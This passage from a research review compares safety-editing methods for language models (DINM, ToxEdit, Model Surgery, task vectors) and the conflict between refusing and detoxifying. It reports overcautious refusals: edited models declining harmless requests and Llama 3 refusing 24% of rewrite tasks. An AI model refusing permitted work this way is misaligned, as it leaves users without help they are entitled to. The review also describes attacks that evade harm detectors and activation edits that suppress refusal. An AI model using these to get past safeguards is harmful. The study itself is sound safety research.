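Their tests for side effects covered trivia, summarization and the fluency of replies to harmful inputs. Lu and colleagues added a test of whether the edit changed how the model answers harmless requests. They gave the original and edited models the same harmless requests with the same safety prompt, and used a separate language model to measure how close the two answers were in meaning. A score near 100 means that the answers had nearly the same meaning before and after the edit.

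They also measured fluency on replies to harmless requests. The measure is the entropy of the short phrases in a reply,

$$\text{fluency} = -\sum_k P(k)\,\log_2 P(k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of phrase $k$ among all the phrases. A reply made of eight different phrases scores 3, and a reply that repeats one phrase scores 0. Long, varied answers score highest, so a short refusal scores lower than a full answer even if its English is perfect.

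| DINM, as re-tested by Lu and colleagues | Generalization, unedited | Generalization, edited | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency, unedited | Fluency, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32.97 | 99.40 | 3.92 | 7.89 | 1.20 |
| Llama-2 7B | 43.51 | 86.74 | 13.55 | 7.66 | 3.43 |
| Mistral-7B (chat version) | 20.63 | 73.95 | 66.16 | 7.41 | 6.69 |

DINM's highest generalization score was on Llama-3, where the edited model gave "safe" replies to 99.40% of harmful inputs other than the one used for the edit. But its answers to harmless requests had almost nothing in common with the original model's answers, and its fluency was 1.20, which corresponds to a reply with only two or three equally common phrases. Any coherent answer or refusal has more phrases than that, so the replies must have been mostly repetition or close to empty.

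The printed examples are consistent with the numbers. When asked what food would suit a sick girlfriend, the edited Llama-3 refused and then kept repeating "I'm sorry". An edited Llama-2 refused to compare Python and JavaScript and called the question unreasonable. Mistral, asked for a house in ASCII art, repeated that it was an "AI developed by AI". These responses show over-refusal, broken text, or both, and the similarity score cannot distinguish between these failures.

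The three models do not provide equally strong evidence. The Llama-2 defense scores match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal for both the unedited and edited models, so they add no independent test of the defense. The Mistral model is a chat version, whereas the original DINM experiments used a base model. The edited Mistral model was damaged least but also had the lowest generalization score.

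The older tests for side effects missed almost all of this. The edited Llama-3 answered 62.98% of trivia questions correctly, down from 64.83%, and its summarization score fell by less than one point. In Mistral, three different editing methods left the trivia score at exactly 59.57%, which suggests that this test is barely sensitive to such edits. Lu and colleagues do not explain how a model can pass a trivia test but fail to suggest food for a sick person.

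A high similarity score is not enough either, because an edit that changes nothing scores 100. FT-L, which fine-tunes one layer on the safe reply, kept Mistral's harmless answers 95.40% similar to the originals, but its generalization score was 19.75, slightly below the unedited model's.

### ToxEdit: editing a copy of one layer

Lu and colleagues concluded that an edit should affect only requests that call for a refusal. Their method, ToxEdit, keeps the original weights, adds an edited copy of one layer's value vectors, and uses a detector to choose between the two versions.

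The detector is a linear classifier that reads the residual stream $h$ at the last token of the input, after a safety prompt and the user's request. Its training set contained harmful questions asked plainly, harmful questions inside attack prompts, and harmless requests. Lu and colleagues trained one classifier for each layer and installed the detector at the layer where it worked best, which was between layers 10 and 15 in all three models. These layers come well before the late layers that DINM edits, and their position is consistent with the idea that chat models detect harm before they determine the wording of a reply.

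To make the edited copy, they took ten training steps that raised the probability of a refusal to one harmful prompt. They dropped DINM's constraint on ordinary answers, because harmless requests should never reach the copy. The feed-forward block of the chosen layer then works as follows:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \begin{cases} \sum_i m_i v_i & \text{if } w \cdot h + b < 0 \quad (\text{harmless}) \\[2pt] \sum_i m_i v_i^{*} & \text{if } w \cdot h + b > 0 \quad (\text{harmful}) \end{cases}$$

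Here $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights, $v_i$ are the original value vectors and $v_i^{*}$ the edited ones. The keys stay the same, so the activations $m_i$ do too. When the classifier correctly labels a request harmless, the model runs on its original weights, so the edit cannot affect the answer.

In all three models, ToxEdit's generalization score was about 98, and its similarity on harmless requests ranged from 94.62 to 98.02. The results for Llama-3 with and without the detector show which part does the work:

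| Llama-3 8B | Generalization | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.97 | – | 7.89 |
| DINM | 99.40 | 3.92 | 1.20 |
| ToxEdit without its detector | 99.29 | 6.71 | 2.47 |
| ToxEdit | 98.55 | 95.36 | 8.07 |

Without the detector, every request goes through the edited copy, and the result is nearly as bad as DINM's, though the generalization score rises slightly. The edit itself therefore pushes the model towards refusal or repetition whether or not a request is harmful. The detector limits the damage by controlling when the edited copy is used.

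The detector is the method's weak point. If an attack makes a request look harmless to the detector, the original, vulnerable weights answer it. When Lu and colleagues tested a detector trained without attack prompts, the score for the same question inside a different attack prompt fell from 98.96 to 75.88. An unfamiliar kind of attack could have a similar effect, and Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording can lower a model's internal harm signal.

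Errors in the other direction lead to over-refusal. When Lu and colleagues trained the detector on 500 harmful and 500 safe prompts from other sources, the defense scores remained close to 100, but similarity on harmless requests fell to 65. The harmless requests whose replies they print are about food, ASCII art and programming, and none sounds alarming. A fair test of over-refusal would need many harmless questions that sound alarming, like the question about aiming a slingshot that opens their paper.

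Despite its name, ToxEdit also does not prevent toxic wording in the ordinary sense. Its detector classifies requests, so if a model insulted someone who asked how long to boil an egg, the detector would classify the question as harmless and leave the original weights in use.

### Pseudo-detoxification

Dong and colleagues examined the content of "safe" replies to harmful prompts from models edited with DINM. They edited several models on 50 items from SafeEdit and counted the unsafe replies. A second program flagged repetitive replies, such as those where one token dominates, the same phrases fill most of the text, or the ending loops. They set it to catch only extreme cases, so its count leaves out milder damage.

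After editing, the models gave almost no unsafe replies, but most produced repetition instead. The replies of Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B consisted almost entirely of repeated sequences. In one illustration, the reply to the question about hacking a cash machine is just the word "Car" repeated. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition. Dong and colleagues named the pattern *pseudo-detoxification* because the safety score rises even though the model has learned no meaningful refusal.

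All the edits in this test used ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0005. The learning rate scales how far each step moves the weights. Wang and colleagues used the same values for Llama-2, but their learning rate for Mistral was 50 times smaller. Mistral's collapse at the higher rate is therefore not a test of the edit they published, although their own Mistral examples also contain repetition.

Dong and colleagues also tested five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and between 1 and 15 steps. Stronger edits produced fewer unsafe replies and more repetition. For Mistral, the smaller rates reduced unsafe replies only to a moderate level, and repetition rose as unsafe replies fell. This is hard to reconcile with the 96.84% generalization that Wang and colleagues reported for Mistral at the smallest of these rates. Some of the difference could come from the model version, the prompts, the judge,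 or broken replies that the earlier classifier labeled as safe.

Their remedy is to count *failures*, which include both unsafe and repetitive replies. In the invented set of 100 replies, suppose a further edit turns the 30 polite, useful answers into repeated words and changes nothing else. The safe score from the judge of actual help rises from 60% to 90%. The toxicity scorer's score stays at 93%, because neither the helpful answers nor the repeated words contain abuse. The number of failures stays at 50, because the 30 replies have only moved from unsafe to repetitive, and the number of real refusals also stays at 50.

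The failure count also has gaps. It counts a clear refusal as a failure if the reply then repeats itself. More seriously, Dong and colleagues calculated the count on harmful prompts, so a model that politely refused every request, including the one about food for a sick person, would have no failures. Researchers therefore need to pair the count with another measure, such as the similarity test on harmless requests that Lu and colleagues introduced.

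Repetition can make a model look safer on either target, because a scorer that checks only for bad content will pass meaningless text. The GPT2-XL model that Das and colleagues edited got a low toxicity score for repetitive text, and GPT-2 got one for nonsense after one version of the ProFS edit. Neither result came from confusing toxic language with harmful compliance.

Confusing the two targets inflates safety scores even when every reply is fluent. This happens when someone uses a toxicity scorer to check whether a model has stopped helping with harmful tasks. In the invented set, the toxicity scorer passes 35 polite replies that help with harmful tasks. The reverse mistake, using a judge of harmful help to check for toxic language, would pass a model that gives safe advice with an insult in every sentence. Wang and colleagues avoided this confusion in their defense scores by training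 a classifier on answers to harmful questions, so the weaknesses that the re-tests found in those scores come mostly from broken text and a lack of harmless requests. They did confuse the two targets when they used the Jigsaw probe to explain why DINM works.

Some edits still succeed under the stricter count. Human annotators found that Qwen2-7B gave 88 unsafe replies to 100 English attacks before the DINM edit and 3 afterwards, and the model barely repeated itself. DINM can therefore teach a model to refuse, but Dong and colleagues had to choose the learning rate and number of steps separately for each model. For Llama-2, the best learning rate was a fifth of the one Wang and colleagues used. Even these settings did not carry over reliably, as the English results on a new set of 100 items, 60 from SafeEdit and 40 from another benchmark, differed from those on the 50 items used for tuning.

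Dong and colleagues also applied ten edits to each model, one after another, and tested it on all ten attacks after each edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2. Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen3-8B began producing repetitive text, while Ministral-8B became less safe as the edits interfered with one another. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits. The experiment used a single random order, and another order might have worked better for some models, but a developer who wants to fix many failures in one deployed model would face the same risk.

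Dong and colleagues also translated the 100 items into eight languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Bengali and Thai, and attacked models that they had edited in English. For most models, the edit gave much less protection against the translated attacks. Qwen2-7B edited with DINM was again the main exception.

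## One editing method tried on both targets

An edit made in English often protects a model poorly against the same attack in Thai. Toxic wording and harmful compliance are further apart than two languages, yet several papers report results on both under one method name. The *recipe* may carry over, meaning that researchers can repeat the procedure on new data to get a second edited model suited to the second target. Or the *edit* may carry over, meaning that a model edited against one failure also does better on the other with no further changes.

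Suppose a developer has edited a chat model to stop it insulting people. If only the editing method carries over to harmful requests, the developer still has to collect examples of refusals and run the method again before the model will decline to explain how to hack a cash machine. If the edit itself carries over, the model will decline without this extra work.

### Model Surgery

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, a different team from the one behind SafeEdit, tried one recipe on three targets: toxic wording, resistance to attack prompts, and the emotional tone of replies. They began by training a linear probe on examples of the unwanted behavior and its opposite, using the residual stream averaged over all the tokens of a text. They then searched the feed-forward blocks for weights that point away from the probe. Llama models give each value vector a second key, the gate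 vector, whose match with the stream largely decides how strongly the value vector switches on. Llama-2 7B has 352,256 gate vectors, and the search picked the 16,384 most opposed to the probe. The edit adds the probe $W$ to each of them, scaled by a constant $\alpha$ close to 1:

$$g_i \;\leftarrow\; g_i + \alpha W.$$

Adding a toxicity probe to a model's gate vectors can make the model less toxic by switching on value vectors that favor civil words. In a toy version, the stream has two entries, rudeness varies along the second, and the probe is (0, 1). The gate vector (0.2, −1) has a match of −3.6 with the rude stream (2, 4), so its value vector stays off. Adding the probe with $\alpha$ at 1.08 changes the gate vector to (0.2, 0.08), which raises the match to 0.72 and switches the value vector on. If that value vector favors civil words, the block now counteracts rudeness whenever the stream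 turns rude. For the civil stream (2, 0), the match is 0.4 both before and after, so the edit has no effect. Wang, Yue and colleagues give this as the reason the edit spares other abilities, since the streams for tasks such as maths problems are almost at right angles to their probes.

The recipe assumes that value vectors that are inactive during abuse will push away from abuse once activated. This explanation is rough, because the other key in a Llama block can reverse the direction of the push, and the paper's equations omit that key. The evidence that the edit works is experimental. The published edit lowered toxicity on the challenge prompts of RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4% to 5.17%. Doing the opposite, subtracting the probe from the gate vectors most similar to it, lowered toxicity only to 34.8%, and adding a random vector in place of the probe left it at 41.2%.

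Between the first target and the second, Wang, Yue and colleagues changed the model, the data and the probe:

| | Toxic wording | Resistance to attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model edited | Llama-2 7B, base | Llama-2 7B, chat |
| Data for the probe | Jigsaw comments | 500 replies to attack prompts, some refusing and some harmful |
| Probe accuracy on held-out text | 89.75% | 96.00% |
| What the test measures | Toxicity of continuations (lower is better) | Share of attack prompts refused (higher is better) |
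| Unedited | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| Edited | 5.17% | 77.4% |
| General ability, before and after | 35.9, 34.9 | 38.5, 37.5 |

The method worked on both targets but had a smaller effect on the second. Toxicity fell by 90%, while the share of attack prompts that the chat model failed to refuse fell by about a third, from 35.4% to 22.6%. Refusals rose in all five categories of request, from hate speech (72.3% to 84.2%) to misinformation (39.6% to 54.9%). Applying the refusal edit in the opposite direction lowered the average refusal rate to 49.5%, so the probe's direction does affect refusal. But the probe was trained on replies, not requests, and may have captured how refusals are worded without any information about which requests should be refused. The tests of general ability cover maths, reasoning and factual questions, so they would not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless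 requests that contain alarming words.

Given a prompt that breaks off after "every pain-in-the", the unedited model supplies the vulgar ending, while the model with the toxicity edit supplies "neck" at $\alpha = 0.8$ and "soul" at $\alpha = 1.0$. The edit also works on hateful text that contains no swearing. On ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of such statements about social groups, it reduced toxicity from 79.1% to 39.9%. After a list of slurs against Native Americans, the unedited model repeated one of the statements, while the edited model wrote that they "are the original people of the land". The edit carried over from abusive comments to implicit hate without a refit, but both are forms of toxic wording.

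Wang, Yue and colleagues tested the toxicity edit, unchanged, on one other target, negative emotion, though only as a baseline for a further experiment. They wanted a model that was negative in tone but not toxic, so they trained a second probe, for negative emotion, on the model they had already edited against toxicity. Before any edit, 63.7% of the model's replies to negative prompts were negative. After the toxicity edit alone the figure was 65.3%, so removing toxicity had not made the replies less negative. After the second edit it was 74.2%, and toxicity stayed at 5.42%. They report no similar test of how the toxicity edit affects refusal, which would have linked their two main experiments. They made the toxicity edit on a base model, which does not refuse reliably enough for an edit to strengthen or weaken that behavior.

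Dong and colleagues call DINM the only knowledge-editing method that chooses where to edit in a "toxicity-driven" way. Model Surgery also chooses which weights to edit by toxicity, using a probe trained on abusive comments, whereas DINM compares a refusal with a compliant reply. The claim therefore holds only if "toxicity" means harmful compliance or if Model Surgery does not count as knowledge editing.

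### Subtracting a task vector

An older recipe needs no probe. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on some task, subtract the original weights from the new ones, and call the difference a *task vector*. Subtracting that vector from the original model should make the model worse at the task:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \lambda\tau,$$

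where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If a model had only two weights, (1.0, 0.5), and training on abusive text moved them to (1.2, 0.9), the task vector would be (0.2, 0.4). Subtracting half of it gives (0.9, 0.3), a small step in the direction opposite to the training.

In the test on toxic wording, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 raised the share of toxic generations from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight-change vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic generations and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so not just any change to the weights would have worked.

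Ilharco and colleagues also used subtraction to make image models forget how to recognize things such as traffic signs and handwritten digits. In the largest model, average accuracy on eight such tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general image test fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Because the method works on targets as unrelated as abusive language and traffic signs, its success on refusals is very weak evidence that refusals and toxic wording have anything in common inside a model.

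Subtracting task vectors did poorly on refusals in the one comparison that covers both targets, where Wang, Yue and colleagues tested it against their own method, Model Surgery. On toxic wording, subtraction lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score of Llama-2 7B from 51.4% to 17.3%, but it barely changed the ToxiGen score (79.1% to 73.1%) and reduced general ability more than Model Surgery did. On attack prompts, refusals were essentially unchanged (64.6% to 64.0%). General ability hardly changed either, so the subtraction may have been weak. Wang, Yue and colleagues note that general ability dropped sharply when they pushed fine-tuning and task vectors far enough to approach Model Surgery's results, which suggests a bad trade-off more than an absence of any effect.

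One explanation for the trade-off is that a task vector contains everything the fine-tuning changed, including how to write fluent text on the subject. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) describes a way to remove the part shared with other task vectors. The researchers built toxic vectors for Llama-2 7B by fine-tuning it on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, then removed whatever these had in common with seven task vectors from models trained on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and left reasoning and general knowledge largely intact. The paper's scores for plain task vectors come from an earlier publication, so its finding that they fail on toxicity is not an independent replication. Its own test covers only toxic wording.

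*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists toxic language, demographic bias and restricted domain knowledge as things that subtraction can weaken or remove. Restricted knowledge is the closest of these to harmful compliance, but removing it would differ from teaching the model to refuse. A model that had lost its knowledge of cash machines might still try to help someone hack one, and give bad advice. The survey also warns that weight edits do not add up as neatly as ordinary vectors, because the network does not respond to them linearly.

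### What SafeEdit's tables suggest

Two results in the SafeEdit paper look like tests of whether toxicity edits carry over to harmful compliance. One concerns Ext-Sub, a refinement of task-vector subtraction. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) designed it, in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, to remove only the unwanted part of what a badly trained model has learned. They train two small add-on modules for the same model, an "expert" on ordinary instructions and an "anti-expert" on bad ones. For each row of weights, they add the two modules' unit vectors to get a shared direction, and treat the part of the anti-expert's row outside that direction as its defect.

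Suppose the expert's row is (1, 0) and the anti-expert's is (0, 1). The shared direction is the diagonal between them. The anti-expert's component along it is (0.5, 0.5), and the remainder, (−0.5, 0.5), is the defect. Subtracting the defect from the expert's row gives (1.5, −0.5), while subtracting the anti-expert's whole row would give (1, −1).

Hu and colleagues used Ext-Sub against toxic wording and against false answers, training a separate anti-expert for each. They trained the toxicity anti-expert on instructions that ChatGPT had written to fit toxic online comments. They then gave an edited LLaMA-7B model 200 instructions, half of them toxic, and scored its replies with Detoxify. The share scoring above 0.8 fell from 12.5% to 9.0%, and to 6.0% with a stronger subtraction. The edit against false answers raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions,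 from 33.3% to 36.0%.

They also subtracted both defects from one model. Its toxic share was 5.0% or 7.0%, depending on the order of subtraction, compared with 9.0% when they subtracted only the toxic defect at the same strength. Subtracting the module trained on falsehoods therefore seems to have lowered toxicity too, which is a small sign that an edit for one target can affect the other. The difference is only four to eight replies out of 200, though the model trained on their other instruction set shows a similar drop.

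Wang and colleagues later ran Ext-Sub on SafeEdit as a rival to DINM. The table compares it with DINM's safety prompt used alone, without any change to the weights:

| Safe replies (%) | Llama-2, unedited | Llama-2, Ext-Sub | Llama-2, prompt only | Mistral, unedited | Mistral, Ext-Sub | Mistral, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 84.30 | 85.70 | 88.96 | 50.00 | 54.22 | 86.67 |
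| Other attack prompt | 22.00 | 43.96 | 53.33 | 47.22 | 42.11 | 73.63 |
| Other question | 46.59 | 59.22 | 63.41 | 43.26 | 74.33 | 62.22 |
| Both replaced | 21.15 | 46.81 | 55.33 | 48.70 | 41.81 | 74.81 |
| **Average** | **43.51** | **58.92** | **65.26** | **47.30** | **53.12** | **74.33** |

Ext-Sub did worse on average than the two-sentence safety prompt in both models. In Mistral, it lowered the score on both tests with a new attack prompt, and all of its average gain came from one test. Readers who know that Ext-Sub began as a method for reducing toxic wording could easily take these results as proof that toxicity edits do not stop harmful compliance.

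That reading depends on which data Wang and colleagues used to train Ext-Sub's modules. They write only that it uses "helpful and toxic instructions" from an unnamed training dataset. If this was Hu's data, the table would be a direct test of a toxicity edit on harmful requests, and the 15-point gain in Llama-2 would be modest evidence that the edit carries over. They more likely used SafeEdit's training set of 4,050 attacks with safe and unsafe replies, as they did for their other baselines. They also report that Mistral began to reject reasonable questions after Ext-Sub, and explain that it tended to produce replies similar to the training examples. Training on abusive comments would be unlikely to teach a model to apologize and decline. If they did use SafeEdit's data, the table shows that Ext-Sub works badly when trained for refusal, and it gives no evidence of what a toxicity edit would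 do.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well DINM's edits generalize across SafeEdit's categories. They edited a model on an item from one category and attacked it with items from all nine, using only attacks that had worked on the original model. In Llama-2, edits on "offensiveness" items stopped 76.27% of the attacks in the "illegal activities" category, and edits on illegal activities stopped 75.25% of the offensiveness attacks. In Mistral, every such figure was above 95%.

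SafeEdit's offensiveness items, like its items about crime, are requests that the edit trains the model to decline. The scores therefore show that an edit carries over unchanged from refusing one kind of request to refusing another. They don't measure whether the edited model uses fewer insults when it answers a request, so they don't link reducing rude language to refusing to help with crime.

The scores also suggest that the categories hardly matter. In Llama-2, all but one of the 72 scores between different categories lie between 73% and 80%. If the edit had taught the model about particular harms, its protection should transfer better between related categories, such as physical and mental harm, than between distant ones. A general push towards refusal would produce similarly uniform scores even if the model had no stored toxicity.

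### Toxicity edits in chat models

To learn whether a toxicity edit also affects harmful compliance, researchers need a model that can refuse, an edit aimed only at toxic wording, and a set of harmful requests. Studies from 2025 come close, but none combines all three.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), researchers suppressed toxic output in Google's Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split the residual stream into many features, few of them active at once. They found the toxic features in the base model, then applied the same autoencoders to the instruction-tuned version. At moderate strengths, the edited instruction-tuned model still explained the history of swear words and why slurs cause harm, much as the unedited one did, but with some of the offensive words censored or garbled. The researchers called this the ideal outcome because they wanted to mute toxic language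 without erasing the model's knowledge of it.

The same result gives developers concerned with harmful compliance a reason to doubt the edit. An edit that removes certain words but keeps a model's knowledge and willingness to talk is unlikely to stop it from writing a guide to phishing. However, the questions were all harmless, so the experiment does not show how the edit affected the model's refusals.

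Papers that apply one technique to both targets generally refit it for each. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses steering vectors on both, but computes them from separate data. The vectors for attack resistance come from harmful and harmless requests, and those for toxicity come from 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic samples built with RealToxicityPrompts. The tasks also have opposite aims, since the toxicity task steers a model away from unsafe text, while the other tries to make it answer harmful requests, with the instruction to begin its reply with "Sure". Success on both would show that the technique is flexible, but not that a vector that reduces insults also increases refusals.

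The word "generalization" can also obscure the difference between the two targets. *UniDetox* (2025) fine-tunes models on a small set of detoxifying text generated with GPT-2 XL. The text also reduced toxicity in other models and in "out-of-distribution" domains that the method had not covered. Those domains were other kinds of toxic text, so the edit generalized within toxic wording. Prepending a safety prompt did not reduce toxicity in UniDetox's experiments, whereas in SafeEdit, DINM's short safety prompt raised Llama-2's average score on attacks by more than 20 points without any edit. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and a chat model has learned to follow instructions, but a remedy that helps with one target need not help with the other.

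### Toxicity and refusal inside one model

If toxic wording and refusal share internal mechanisms, an edit to one might well affect the other. The evidence is indirect, and some of it suggests overlap.

One point of comparison between the two targets is layer depth. Wang, Yue and colleagues repeated their toxicity edit on Llama-2 7B, leaving out a quarter of its 32 layers at a time. Leaving out the first quarter made little difference, with a score of 6.18% on RealToxicityPrompts compared with 5.17% for the full edit. Leaving out the second quarter weakened the edit most (23.1%), followed by the third (18.9%) and the last (9.26%). *Tripwire* (2026) looked for "safety neurons", the units involved in triggering refusals, and found that in Llama-2 they are most numerous in layers 12 to 16, also in the second quarter. In Qwen2.5-7B they are mostly in later layers, 15 to 21.

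The match is real but weak, because each layer of Llama-2 has 11,008 gate vectors and does many other things. Two sets of units can be concentrated in the same layers without sharing any. The figure showing where *Tripwire*'s safety neurons lie is captioned "Toxic Neurons", so a reader who saw only the figure would think that someone had already located toxicity there.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) offers a closer comparison by measuring the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a persona vector, a direction that corresponds to a character the model can adopt. At layer 20 it was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while random vectors stayed within 0.05 of zero. Adopting the persona therefore pushes slightly against refusal. The overlap is small, since removing the refusal component from a unit vector with a cosine of −0.28 would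 shorten it by only about 4%. A persona also differs from toxic wording, although a model playing a vicious character would presumably produce some.

Arditi and colleagues found a reason to expect some overlap between the two targets before safety training. They compared each chat model's refusal direction with the residual stream activations of the corresponding base model. Similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat model, so they concluded that safety training reuses an existing distinction. Reblitz-Richardson's cosine of 0.155 between the base and chat versions of the refusal direction in OLMo-3 can be consistent with this finding, because as long as the cosine is positive, harmful and harmless prompts still differ on average along the chat direction in the base model. A base model thus has the beginnings of a harm signal alongside its toxic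 value vectors, but how far the two overlap remains an open question.

The harm detector that Zhao and colleagues built from requests comes closest to a cross-test within a single chat model. Unchanged, it caught most hateful text in Llama-2, which is substantial overlap, but less than half in Llama-3 and Qwen2 until they added a few examples of such text. In those two models, the method of building the detector transferred far better than the detector itself. However, the detector was tested on text that the model did not write, and a model may not use the same internal activity to read hateful text as to write it.

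Wang and colleagues also provide a measurement in the other direction. After they edited Mistral to refuse, its toxicity as measured by a probe fell by 2.72%. This suggests that an edit strong enough to transform the model's refusals left its stored tendency towards abusive words almost unchanged, so the figure is more useful as a check on carry-over than as an explanation of the refusals. They did not measure how abusive the edited model's output was.

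No study published by October 2026 appears to have directly compared the two targets using one editing method. Such a study would take two directions from one chat model at the same layer and token position, one by contrasting its abusive and civil replies and the other by contrasting the harmful requests it refuses with the harmless ones it answers. The cosine between the directions would be a first indication of how related they are, but removing each in turn and measuring both insults and refusals each time would give stronger evidence.

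Joad and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on different kinds of refusal by removing the safety direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and measuring which refusals remained. The design isn't specific to refusal, so abusive replies could be added as another category. The experiment would then show whether removing the toxicity direction makes a model lose any of its refusals, and whether a model that can no longer refuse also becomes ruder.

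## When refusing and avoiding toxic language conflict

A moderator might paste an abusive comment into a chat model and ask for a civil version. The model has to keep the comment's point while removing the toxic wording, so a model that refuses all hateful input cannot help reduce toxic language in this case.

### Rewriting offensive text

In 2024, PAN, a series of research competitions on text analysis, set this task under the name "text detoxification". Systems had to rewrite offensive sentences as civil ones with the same meaning. The data covered nine languages, including English, Russian, Hindi and Amharic, with 1,000 pairs of offensive and civil sentences in each. Competitors could use 400 pairs per language for development, and the organizers kept the other 600 for the test.

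*SomethingAwful at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Pletenev, 2024) used the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's chat model Llama 3 without further training. The prompt explained that the task was to rewrite the text in non-toxic language, but the model still refused 94 English sentences, 24% of the total. In some replies, the model said that it could not write hateful content. In others, it responded as if the user had aimed the offensive sentence at it, and advised the user that being aggressive would not help. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases could easily miss the second kind of reply.

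Pletenev tried two remedies. One put ten example rewrites in the prompt, and the other altered the model's internal activity in a way that made refusals less likely.

| Llama 3 70B | Refusals in English | Refusals in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 94 (24%) | 59 (15%) |
| Altered activity | 47 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 5 (1%) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Pletenev concludes that the internal change plays a crucial role, but the ten examples alone produced most of the effect. This matters because examples affect only the prompt that contains them, while a change that suppresses refusal could also make the model help with dangerous tasks. The paper reports no test of how the altered model responds to harmful requests.

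The competition's main score shows why a refusal is a bad outcome here. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, give it as

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{STA}(y_i)\cdot \mathrm{SIM}(x_i, y_i)\cdot \mathrm{FL}(x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an offensive sentence and $y_i$ is the system's version of it. STA is the probability that $y_i$ is not toxic, according to a classifier. SIM measures how close the two sentences are in meaning, and FL measures how closely the spelling of $y_i$ matches a rewrite by a person, as a rough stand-in for fluency. All three lie between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented:

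| Output | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rewrite | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Offensive sentence copied unchanged | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Polite refusal | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A system that rewrites all 100 sentences this well has a joint score of 0.57. If it refuses 24 of them and rewrites the rest equally well, its joint score falls to 0.43, while its average STA rises slightly, from 0.95 to 0.96. A developer who looked only at toxicity would therefore see a small improvement, and one who counted refusals as safe replies would see 24 successes.

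Pletenev's final system combined the altered Llama 3, prompted with ten examples, with a separate model for Amharic. It averaged 0.431 on the joint score, compared with 0.302 for simply deleting listed swear words and 0.126 for copying the input. Human judges gave it 0.77, compared with 0.85 for human rewrites, but preferred it to the human rewrites in Spanish, German and Russian.

These scores do not show how much the refusals had lowered performance, because Pletenev gives no joint score for the unaltered model with the same ten examples. The nearest comparison is the 70-billion model with five examples, which averaged 0.409, against 0.417 for the altered model with ten. But the 70-billion model's scores are identical to those of the much smaller 8-billion version in six of the nine languages, which suggests a copying error in the paper.

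Later models still refuse such requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 or earlier by asking them to detoxify three English collections of offensive text. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection. These rates count replies that rewrote the text but added moral advice as refusals, so they overstate how often a user got nothing useful.

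The subject of the text affected the refusals. The share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refused texts as in the whole data, and the share about religion was 1.49 times as high. For gender and sex the ratio was only 0.81. A moderation tool built on a model with this pattern would leave attacks on some groups untouched more often than attacks on others. In the collection with the highest refusal rates, about 20% of the refused texts contained a swear word. Im and colleagues conclude that swear words matter less than how hateful a text is overall, although the figure may be low partly because that collection contains few swear words.

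Some of these refusals may not be mistakes. Im and colleagues classify a request by its instruction, so they count every refusal to detoxify a text as false, whatever the text says. But a politely worded threat is still a threat, and some people would want a model to refuse to write one. The competition's score does not account for this, because it rewards keeping the original meaning.

The rewriting task needs its own target, which is civil wording that keeps the original meaning. Developers who edit a model to refuse more should include rewriting requests among the harmless requests they use to check for over-refusal. Refusals can sometimes be reduced without changing the model. Im and colleagues reduced them from 11.78% to 1.09% by having the model rewrite the text in Chinese and translating the result back into English.

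### Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die is usually looking for support, and a refusal can leave them without it. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models about 3,200 social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, then scored each reply for refusal and for risk. Refusals included replies that only sent the person elsewhere or offered sympathy that would fit almost any post. The risk score used 29 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply missed signs of danger, gave inaccurate information or agreed with harmful beliefs. A separate language model, GPT-5-nano, did both kinds of scoring without being told which model had written the reply.

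Ranking models by low refusal rates alone can favor a model whose replies are more often risky. On the Reddit posts, Google's medical model MedGemma refused 0.7% of the time, compared with 21.5% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but 63.9% of MedGemma's replies had at least one risk, versus 49.3% of Phi-4-mini's.

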